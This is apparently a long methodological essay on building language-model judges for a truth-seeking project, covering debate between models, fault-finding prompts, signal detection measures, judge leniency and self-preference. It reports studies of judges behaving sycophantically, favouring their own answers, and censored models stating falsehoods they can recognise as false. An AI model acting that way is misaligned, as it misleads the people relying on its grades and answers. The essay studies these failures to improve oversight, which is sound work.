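The post's text leaves out much of what a reader would need to assess the result. It doesn't state how many answers the judge graded or how many people graded them, and it gives no confidence interval. The number of answers makes a large difference. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.595 on 50 answers has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.75. On 200 answers, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.68. (Both sample sizes are invented.)

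Choosing the best of a dozen judges probably also inflated the figure, unless the researchers tested the winner on fresh answers, which the post doesn't mention. If twelve judges all had a true correlation of 0.50 with human scores, and each was measured on 50 answers with independent sampling error, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.66. Judges that grade the same answers share some of that error, so the inflation would be smaller.

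Neither the post nor *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* gives the judge's prompts or explains how the debate ran. The latter lists "self-debate" as a way for a model to generate its answer rather than to grade one. The two posts also describe the qualities differently, with curiosity mentioned only in the software's description and clearing up confusion only in the main post, so it is unclear exactly what the judge's instructions ask for.

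The researchers also used the judge to rank models and found large differences, with DeepSeek and GPT models ranked highest. All the models predate mid-2024, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

### How a debate-based judge works

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is correct. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

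To grade a single answer, the debaters can argue about its grade. With the timing and word limits that Carro and colleagues used, such a debate could run as follows:

1. A program gives two copies of a model the question, the answer and the rubric. One copy has to argue for a high grade and the other for a low grade.
2. Both write an opening argument of up to 100 words at the same time, so neither can see the other's.
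3. Each reads the other's argument and responds. After three turns each, the debate ends.
4. The program makes a second transcript with the order of the arguments swapped, in case the judge favours whichever side comes last.
5. The judge reads each transcript, writes its reasons and gives a score. The program averages the two scores.

For the truth-seeking reply about Copernicus, the debater arguing for a high grade could point out that the reply ranks astronomical data above the Pope and names a test. Its opponent could object that good predictions might show only that Copernicus's system is useful for calculation, not that the Earth moves. A judge working alone might miss that objection, but once the opponent raises it, the judge can check whether the reply deals with it.

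One drawback of assigning sides is that a debater may have to defend a grade it would not have given. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, as supporters of debate would hope. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments, so a judge that rewards well-made arguments may favour the wrong side.

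### When debate helps a judge

The evidence is better for human judges than for models. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, whether claims about the disease were true. Some sessions used a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and the rest used consultancy, in which one copy argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the participant could ask questions.

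Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics improved with both debate and consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy was not significant. Rahman and colleagues then tried AI judges. Those with humanlike personas reached 78.5% accuracy, and those without reached 69.8%, about the same as people.

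Carro and colleagues used lesser-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though a coin toss would get 50%. Consultancy didn't help. Model judges, which started from a much higher level, had mixed results:

| Judge model | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
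| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Another of their experiments is closer to LatGPT's situation. They instructed judges to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with a true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. In both cases, debate moved the judge further towards what it already believed. A judge trained on church text might likewise become more certain that Copernicus was wrong after reading a good debate about him. But other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. The judges may also have been playing a part,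 since their beliefs came from an instruction.

Adding more judges and letting them discuss the case didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic can agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect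 in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to summarise. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

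Almost all of debate's effect came from a single critique. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference to the verdicts, so Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one judgment. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the truth-seeking project, a debate with three turns each takes six model calls before the judge even starts, and the post doesn't say whether the rival judges had as many. It would be fairer to compare the debate judge with a plain judge that averages several samples, or with a judge that reads one critique. Elasky and colleagues made a similar comparison on programming problems, giving the judge a second independent consultant in place of a critic. Debate still did better, so extra computing power alone didn't account for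 its advantage in that setting.

Nobody has shown that the same conditions apply to philosophy, and Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The conditions would also be harder to check in philosophy. On a programming problem, researchers can run tests to see whether the critic is better than the judge. On a conceptual question, they would have to compare both with human grades, then read the judge's reasons to see whether it had examined the critic's objections or only repeated them.

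## Telling the judge to look for faults

A debate brings in other models to raise objections, but a researcher can also ask the judge itself for them. Red-team framing, named after security exercises in which one team plays the attacker, means instructions that tell the judge to look for faults and argue against the answer. The rubric and the answer stay the same. Here are three invented versions of one instruction:

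| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Assess how well this answer follows the evidence, then grade it from 1 to 5. |
| Fault-finding | Find the faults in how this answer follows the evidence. Argue against it as strongly as you can, then grade it from 1 to 5. |
| Two-sided | Make the strongest case that this answer follows the evidence and the strongest case that it doesn't, then grade it from 1 to 5. |

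The truth-seeking project's public posts, including *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, do not specify a red-team wording.

### Strictness and discrimination

Telling the judge to look for faults can change how readily it marks answers as flawed and how well it tells flawed answers from sound ones. A stricter judge will catch more flawed answers even if it is no better at telling the two apart.

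Signal detection theory separates the two effects. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. Here the signal is a flaw. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound answers that it flags. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

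The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. The sensitivity d′ measures how well a judge distinguishes flawed answers from sound ones, and it is 0 for a judge that flags both equally often. The criterion c measures the judge's threshold for flagging an answer. It is positive for a judge that tends not to flag answers and negative for one that flags them readily.

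Suppose people have labelled 40 answers as flawed and 60 as sound, and the same judge model grades all 100 under two framings (an invented example):

| | Neutral | Fault-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 20 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Sound answers flagged | 6 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 | 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29 |
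| Criterion c | 0.64 | −0.39 |

The judge's flags rise from 26 to 58, but its discrimination hardly changes. The new prompt looks like a success if we count only the 14 extra flaws it catches, but a slight failure if we look at accuracy, which falls from 74% to 70%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to models that oversee recommendations, warns that accuracy alone can't distinguish a judge that detects flaws better from one that flags more readily.

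If a prompt only moves the judge's threshold, the researcher may not need it, because they can also make the grading stricter by flagging every answer that the neutral judge grades below 4 instead of below 3.

A hundred answers are too few to detect a modest improvement. In the example, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so a prompt that truly raised it by 0.3 could easily appear to have no effect. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among flawed answers as among sound ones.

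### Judges that accept too much

The case for red-team framing is that judge models tend to be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged one another's feedback, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. The prompt may have strengthened this bias, since it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example opened with feedback that the judge correctly accepts.

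Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the other judges but, by a rough comparison, no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Counting rejected invalid feedback as hits and rejected valid feedback as false alarms gives it a d′ of 1.07. A hypothetical judge that rejected 25% of the invalid feedback and accepted 96% of the valid feedback would get 1.08.

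Judges are also lenient about plain statements. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models make 4,800 judgments of whether statements were true. They measured truth-bias, the tendency to judge a statement true regardless of whether it is. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had less truth-bias than other models but more than people. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average truth-bias rates of 59.3% for reasoning models and 71.0% for others, though the gap varied between models. If half the statements were true, an unbiased judge would rate about 50% of them true.

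Three advanced models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* treats this as a sign of sycophancy, but any judge with a lenient threshold for accepting statements as true would show the same pattern, sycophantic or not. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior* distinguishes truth-bias, which is credulity by default, from sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's preferences that models learn because training rewards it.

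Strict red-team instructions might offset a judge's credulity, but a sycophantic judge could respond by supplying the faults that the researcher seems to want. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gives some reason to worry about this. It tested models on fake maths tasks, which contain a contradiction. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of them, and on 70% when counting only samples on which it was competent enough. A model that goes along with an impossible problem may also go along with a prompt that assumes an answer is flawed.

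### Judges that take sides

Some judge models favour one answer to a question that has no agreed answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected ten datasets of questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer, such as whether there are parallel universes. They asked five models to respond to each question by agreeing, disagreeing or calling it debatable. The same models then judged arguments of up to 100 words for each side.

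The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but much less often as judges. On questions that science has not settled, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 78 to 95 percentage points when a judge compared the two arguments and could declare a tie. It fell by 47 to 72 points when the judge scored each argument separately, with equal scores counting as neutral. On moral dilemmas, separate scoring made four models less neutral and Claude 3.5 Haiku more neutral.

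A judge may prefer an argument because it is better written, without taking its side. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation, and often declared a tie when both arguments were well made. But some of the judges' preferences look like positions on the questions themselves. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary infections, they tended to favour "no". A judge that leans towards one side may count an answer's uncertainty as a fault, even if it would have expressed the same uncertainty in its own answer.

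### What a change of prompt does

*Represented but misread* (2026) is the closest of these studies to a test of strict prompts, although its models had to detect AI-written text, not grade arguments. The researchers changed the prompts to make the models more or less ready to answer "AI". In 14 comparisons, the models' answers were mixed enough for their threshold for answering "AI" to move. It shifted reliably in all 14, but d′, which measures how well the models told AI-written text from human text, changed reliably in only three. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

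The threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Telling the judge how many answers are flawed should also move the threshold, but perhaps not far enough. In the same study, base models, which are pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, were told what share of the texts was AI-written. Their judgments shifted only 6–51% as far as those of an observer who took that share fully into account would have.

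Training can have a similar effect. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, mainly shifted the threshold and left sensitivity almost unchanged. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold of a model that answers too liberally, instead of retraining it. Earlier material in the prompt can also make a judge more lenient, as *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports. A researcher who wants a consistently strict judge should therefore start a new conversation for each answer.

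Red-team framing could still improve discrimination. A judge told to argue against an answer might examine a step it would otherwise have skipped. The critics that helped judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments improved discrimination, but they were better than the judges at spotting errors. A judge that plays the critic itself gains no new ability, so any improvement has to come from examining the answer more carefully.

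### Real faults and invented ones

OpenAI's CriticGPT models, released in papers from 2024, are an early example of the trade-off between finding real faults and inventing false ones. OpenAI trained them to critique computer code, partly on programs in which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also invented problems and flagged trivial ones. The researchers could adjust how the system chose among possible critiques to get either a longer list, with more real and more invented bugs, or a shorter list, with fewer of both. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

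This trade gets worse when fewer of the answers are flawed. In the example with 40 flawed answers, 77% of the neutral judge's flags are correct, compared with 59% of the fault-finding judge's. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the neutral judge would flag 5 flawed answers and 9 sound ones. The fault-finding judge would flag 8 or 9 flawed answers and 36 sound ones, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

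### Why truth-seeking answers are easy to attack

False alarms do more damage if they fall mainly on the answers that the rubric is meant to reward. A judge that has to argue against an answer can easily fault unconventional claims and admitted uncertainty. The truth-seeking reply about Copernicus says that heliocentrism "might be true", which a critic can call a failure to commit. It also gives astronomical data more weight than the Pope's word, which a judge trained on church text could count as an error. That judge would find much less to object to in the answer "Heliocentrism is false".

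GPT-judge made a similar mistake even without red-team framing. It tended to misclassify qualified answers. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes a model overseer more likely to reject correct work, because each added step gives the overseer something else to doubt.

An overall d′ can hide this problem. Suppose 30 of the 60 sound answers in the invented example admit uncertainty, and 18 of the fault-finding judge's 24 false alarms are on those 30. The false-alarm rate is then 0.60 for those answers and 0.20 for the rest. A model trained on these grades could improve its score by sounding more certain. Before using the framing, a researcher should calculate the false-alarm rate separately for answers that admit uncertainty and for answers that depart from common opinion.

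### Making objections earn their place

One reply to this worry is that an objection need not affect the grade just because the judge has raised it. The researcher can require each objection to quote the answer, then have a second model call check the objection before it counts. An invented check of the truth-seeking reply could look like this:

| Objection | Quotation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The reply doesn't commit itself. | "might be true" | Rejected: the evidence of 1543 did not settle the question. |
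| The reply assumes that the Pope is always wrong. | None | Discarded: the reply makes no such claim. |
| A useful method of calculation could predict well even if the Earth stood still. | "depending on how well it predicts future observations" | Accepted: the reply doesn't deal with this. |

A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer, but the ruling needs judgment. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives this job to a separate model, the adjudicator, which reads each challenge with its rebuttal and rules that the challenge is valid, the rebuttal is valid, or the matter is unresolved. The adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no belief of its own, and can't see the arguing models' personas.

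The results in *Beyond Consensus* suggest that such a check will be weaker than it sounds. Feedback on a student's program is a set of objections, so Jain and colleagues' judges were doing much the same job as the second call. Most of them accepted at least three-quarters of the invalid items. Requiring quotations would have helped with only some of these. Of the 453 invalid items in the human-labelled data, 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. The other 362 made incorrect suggestions, and an incorrect suggestion can still quote real code.

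Using more checkers helps a little. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models called it invalid raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But 26% of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Until that has been shown on conceptual questions, a person should read a sample of the objections that the checker accepts.

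Quotations also work badly for omissions, because an answer that conceals confusion may contain no faulty sentence to quote. The instructions can let the judge name the missing point and quote the conclusion that depends on it.

### When to use the framing

Red-team framing is useful when a person will review the faults. For instance, a researcher choosing graded examples for a judge's prompt may prefer dismissing several bad objections to missing a flaw that would mislead the judge later. In the example with 40 flawed answers, the fault-finding prompt catches 14 more flawed answers but raises 18 more false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a flaw is at least 1.3 times as bad as having to check a false alarm. With 10 flawed answers in 100, the same prompt would catch only three or four more flawed answers and raise 27 more false alarms, so missing a flaw would have to be nearly eight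 times as bad.

The prompt should explicitly allow the judge to report no serious fault. Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked a side in direct answers until the prompt offered neutrality as an option. A judge asked only for faults may likewise report a serious one when there is none.

A 2 from a judge that has just argued against an answer doesn't mean the same as a 2 from a neutral judge, so fault-finding grades should not serve as absolute scores without a neutral comparison. The researcher can run both prompts on the same human-graded answers and compare their hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′. Running the neutral prompt twice shows how many verdicts change through random sampling alone. If there are enough answers and the fault-finding prompt raises d′ by more than d′ varies between the two neutral runs, the framing has probably improved the judge's discrimination.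 If only the criterion moves, changing the cutoff on the neutral scores is simpler. The framing may also interact with other prompt options, such as showing the judge its own answer, so they are worth testing together.

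## Showing the judge its own answer

Instead of telling the judge what to look for, a researcher can give it something to compare the answer with. In self-answer inclusion, the judge model answers the question itself, and a program places that answer in its grading prompt. This takes two calls:

1. The program sends the judge only the question and stores its reply.
2. In a new conversation, the program sends the question, the stored reply, the candidate (the answer to be graded) and the rubric. The judge then grades the candidate.

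Showing the judge its own answer is a kind of reference-guided judging, in which the judge compares the candidate answer with a reference answer. The reference usually comes from an answer key or an expert.

A different practice includes the judge's answer among the candidates it grades. A judge that favors its own writing can then give itself a high grade. When the judge's answer serves as a reference, it gets no grade but can affect every candidate's grade. The truth-seeking project's posts mention neither practice, so it is unclear which, if either, TruthSeekingGym offers.

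The prompt also has to specify how much authority the reference has. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a strict prompt, under which the judge must ignore the candidate's reasoning, use no outside knowledge, and accept the candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference. That suits an exam with an answer key, but a truth-seeking judge needs to read the reasoning, and its own answer may be wrong. Its prompt should therefore describe the reference as just another attempt at the question.

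### Answering before reading the candidate

The judge writes its own answer in a separate first call so that a fluent wrong answer can't influence it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to an elementary maths problem that it could solve when asked separately. They told it to solve each problem before grading, but with the candidates' answers in the same prompt, it made exactly the same mistake as those answers in many cases. So they had it write its own answer without seeing the others, then showed it that answer as a reference when it graded.

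They compared the three prompts on ten maths questions. The answers came from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 judgments per prompt.

| GPT-4's prompt | Judgments that called a wrong answer correct |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Own answer, written separately, as reference | 3 of 20 |

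The fall from 14 to 3 is large even for such a small test, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The count also covers only wrongly accepted answers, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had a perfect score.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more widely, with 11 judge models grading answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The judge's stored answer is 17 and the candidate's is 11. The grading prompt instructs the judge to solve the problem again and compare the result with both answers, so it may catch a mistake in its stored answer.

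They wanted to know whether a judge that can answer a question is also better at judging other models' answers to it. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answered correctly, J be 1 if it judged the candidate correctly, and A be 1 if the candidate was right, with 0 otherwise. Judges do better on correct candidates, so Lin, Wei and colleagues removed the influence of A with a partial correlation:

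r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

When the judges reasoned step by step without a reference, this was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. With the judge's own answer as the reference, it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33. It rose by about 0.35 on average.

That makes it easier to choose a judge, because the model that answers best is now more likely to judge best. But a higher correlation doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that accepted only answers matching its own would have a correlation of 1 but misjudge every answer to a question it had got wrong. On MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with more answer choices, the method beat plain reasoning only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin, Wei and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, and warn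 that a judge may penalise a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer.

Their results also suggest why a reference might help. Without one, all 11 judges were too lenient. Averaged over the datasets, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. If a judge has already reached a different answer, the mismatch may prompt it to check again.

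### The quality of the reference

A good reference answer can make grading much easier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models grade a small model's answers to hard maths problems, then compared the grades with those of a reliable checking program. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether they matched one. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, far too small to judge hard maths well on its own, reached 0.97 by matching.

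These references came from an answer key, though. The experiment shows that models can compare two answers reliably, so when the reference is the judge's own answer, the main worry is its quality. If that answer is wrong, accurate matching will carry the error into the grade.

A model can judge answers better than it writes them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. On 90 questions about such topics, two Qwen3 models often gave false answers, though they occasionally gave true ones. When asked to classify their own responses as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Showing such a model its own false answer as a reference might make it judge less accurately. The researchers did not test this, but LatGPT could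 have the same problem, since it might recognise a good argument for heliocentrism that it would never have written itself.

### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a judge and the model it grades answer the same yes-or-no questions, with the judge right 70% of the time and the model 60%. The judge accepts the model's answer only if it matches its own. The first column assumes their errors are independent, and the second assumes both are wrong on 25% of the questions.

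| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42% | 55% |
| Only the judge right | 28% | 15% |
| Only the graded model right | 18% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 25% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12/40 = 30% | 25/40 = 62.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 42/60 = 70% | 55/60 = 91.7% |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The judge's overall accuracy is 70% in both columns because, on a yes-or-no question, its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. But it accepts more than twice as many wrong answers when errors are shared as when they are independent. The graded model is right 60% of the time, but it appears right 80% of the time with shared errors and 54% with independent errors.

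In a signal detection analysis that treats wrong answers as the flaws to detect, d′ is almost the same with independent errors (1.05) as with shared ones (1.06), but the criterion rises from 0 to 0.85. Shared errors therefore look like ordinary leniency, but a researcher can't correct them by moving a cutoff because the judge doesn't flag the mistakes it would have made itself.

On questions with many possible answers, two models that make mistakes independently will rarely give the same wrong answer, so the judge would accept far fewer than 30% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers would still match if both models had learned the same misconception from similar training text.

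Researchers can measure the problem for a particular pair of models by giving both models questions with known answers, then filling in the four cells from the results. It's harder to know whether the result carries over to philosophy, because nobody can fill in the cells there.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, provide indirect evidence that models share preferences. They collected over 410,000 pairwise judgments from 21 judge models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. After removing the effect of order, they describe judge k's score for answer i as

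s_ki = γ_k μ_i + u_ki

Here μ_i is how much the judges in general prefer answer i, γ_k is how closely judge k follows that common preference, and u_ki covers patterns on which the judges differ. Even without order effects, the judges' preferences could diverge systematically from people's. Cai and colleagues assume the common preference as part of their structure, and a preference between two answers isn't necessarily an error, so we can't infer from it how often a judge and a graded model will both be wrong. But it is a reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

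### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of similar models. It is an obvious problem when the judge's answer is among the candidates. It may also matter when its answer is used as a reference, since a judge that overrates its own answer will probably score answers that differ from it too low.

An early study by Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether judge models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

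Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong judge often writes the best answer, so it may be right to prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a gold judgment, a stand-in for the answer's real quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. In an invented example, if a judge gives its own answers 4.5 on average and the gold judgments average 4.0, the difference is 0.5. A judge that overrates every model's answers by half a point would get the same result, so it helps to calculate the difference for other models' answers too.

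*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates deserved from undeserved preference in pairwise comparisons:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is how often the judge's own answer is the better one. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term covers cases where the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second covers cases where it wrongly fails to pick it.

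Undeserved wins and missed wins can cancel out. In an invented set of 100 comparisons, the judge's answer is better in 60 and worse in 40. The judge picks its own answer in 30% of the 40, which gives it 12 undeserved wins. It rejects its own answer in 20% of the 60, which gives it 12 missed wins. It therefore picks its own answer 60 times, the same number of times that answer is better, and the total bias is zero. But ILSP is still 30%. The paper treats ILSP as the harmful part because overlooking some of its own good answers doesn't make a judge fairer to the better answers it rejected.

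*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) takes another approach for medical questions. For each answer, it compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by other judge models. Every judge in its Real-POCQi evaluation ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was. This is good evidence that judges don't favour their own answers only because those answers are better. The outside judges can be wrong too, though, and a model could occasionally be right about a merit in its own answer that they missed.

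Removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference, and the paper concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control it. The researchers expected self-preference to increase when they revealed which model wrote each answer, but it decreased slightly, so hiding the names offers little protection. The judge may prefer answers with reasoning similar to its own even when the names are hidden.

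### Questions without a known answer

In maths, a mismatch with a strong judge's answer is useful evidence of an error because there is usually one right answer. Good answers to a conceptual question can differ, and the judge has no answer key to check its own against.

Suppose LatGPT is the judge, and before seeing any candidates it answers that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope. It then uses this answer as the standard for grading. The truth-seeking reply seems evasive by comparison and loses marks for departing from the judge's answer, while a reply that repeats the church's position seems sound and gains marks.

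A judge with those beliefs may well have marked the truth-seeking reply down even without seeing its own answer. But it would then have had only the rubric and the candidate's reply to work from, and it could have assessed whether the reply weighs its sources, as the rubric requires, without deciding whether heliocentrism is true. Including the judge's own answer shifts the grading toward whether the candidate reached the same conclusion.

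The problem gets worse as the graded model improves. If the judge is right on 70% of the yes-or-no questions, the graded model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 34% of the questions. The model is right on 27% and the judge on 7%. If the judge rejects every answer that differs from its own, about four out of five rejected answers are correct. A judge's own answer is most useful when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades, but a researcher hopes to find original thought where the model is more accurate than the judge.

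Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network that contains a loop, a task that has definite right answers but suits matching badly. Checking whether a drawing has a loop is easy. Comparing it with a reference drawing is harder, and a mismatch wouldn't matter, since many other drawings would be just as good. Philosophical questions also seem to allow many good answers, so checking whether an answer deals with the strongest objection may be easier than deciding whether it is equivalent to a reference essay.

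### Giving the self-answer less authority

A researcher can keep some of the benefit by turning the judge's own answer into a list of considerations. After the judge answers the question, the researcher uses another model call to remove the conclusion and list the points a good answer might need to address. For Copernicus, the list might include the accuracy of the planetary tables, the lack of any felt motion, and the fact that nobody had seen the stars shift as the Earth supposedly moved. The judge then checks how the candidate answer deals with each point, regardless of its conclusion. A bare list also removes the judge's writing style, which *Beyond the Surface* identifies as one influence on self-preference.

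*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses a similar idea for training. The researchers list the considerations in a human-written answer and reward the model for the proportion it mentions. They don't penalize it for adding its own considerations or reaching a different conclusion. The method therefore suits human answers of mixed quality, since a poor essay can still contain a few good points. The trained model improved greatly on other kinds of questions and on other measures of truth-seeking. After reading its answers, the researchers thought it had mainly become better at brainstorming considerations, and not obviously better at judging them.

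That reward would need changes before it could serve as a grade. An answer that covers two of the three points about Copernicus scores 0.67 whether or not it also explains that good predictions wouldn't prove that the Earth moves, because that point isn't on the list. Long answers that mention everything would also score well. So the list should help the judge notice omissions, while the grade still comes from the rubric and leaves room for points that aren't on the list.

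Another option is to show the judge answers from several models. If the answers disagree, they show that the question is open and that differing from one of them isn't a fault. Chandak and colleagues similarly suggest that benchmarks list several correct solutions for each question. But if the models all give the same conventional answer, which is likely because they were trained on much of the same text, three versions of it will look more authoritative than one. It would be better to select answers that take different positions than to rely on sampling a few models.

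The researcher can also withhold the judge's own answer until the judge has given a first score. The judge still writes that answer before seeing the candidate, but the program stores it. After grading the candidate, the judge reads its own answer and either keeps the score or changes it and gives a reason. Suppose the judge lowers an unconventional answer from a 4 to a 2. If it does so because the candidate overlooked an objection, its own answer has helped it notice a flaw, but the researcher can keep the 4 if the only reason is that the candidate reached a different conclusion. Fluent writing can still inflate the first score, and the judge may be reluctant to change it, so the researcher should save both scores and compare each with human grades.

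### Testing two prompt options together

A judge that sees its own answer and is told to look for faults could treat every difference from that answer as a fault. To test this, a researcher can have the judge grade the same human-graded answers using a neutral prompt and a fault-finding prompt, each with and without the self-answer. Both prompts that include a self-answer should use the same stored one, so that a difference in self-answer quality isn't mistaken for an effect of the framing.

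Here are invented results for 100 answers to which people gave a mean grade of 3.2:

| | Without self-answer | With self-answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: mean score | 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Fault-finding: mean score | 2.9 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Neutral: Spearman's rho with people | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Fault-finding: Spearman's rho with people | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.05 |

The mean score shows how strict each prompt is. Rank correlation matters more for choosing between prompts, since a researcher can rescale scores that are uniformly too low but can't easily fix a wrong ranking.

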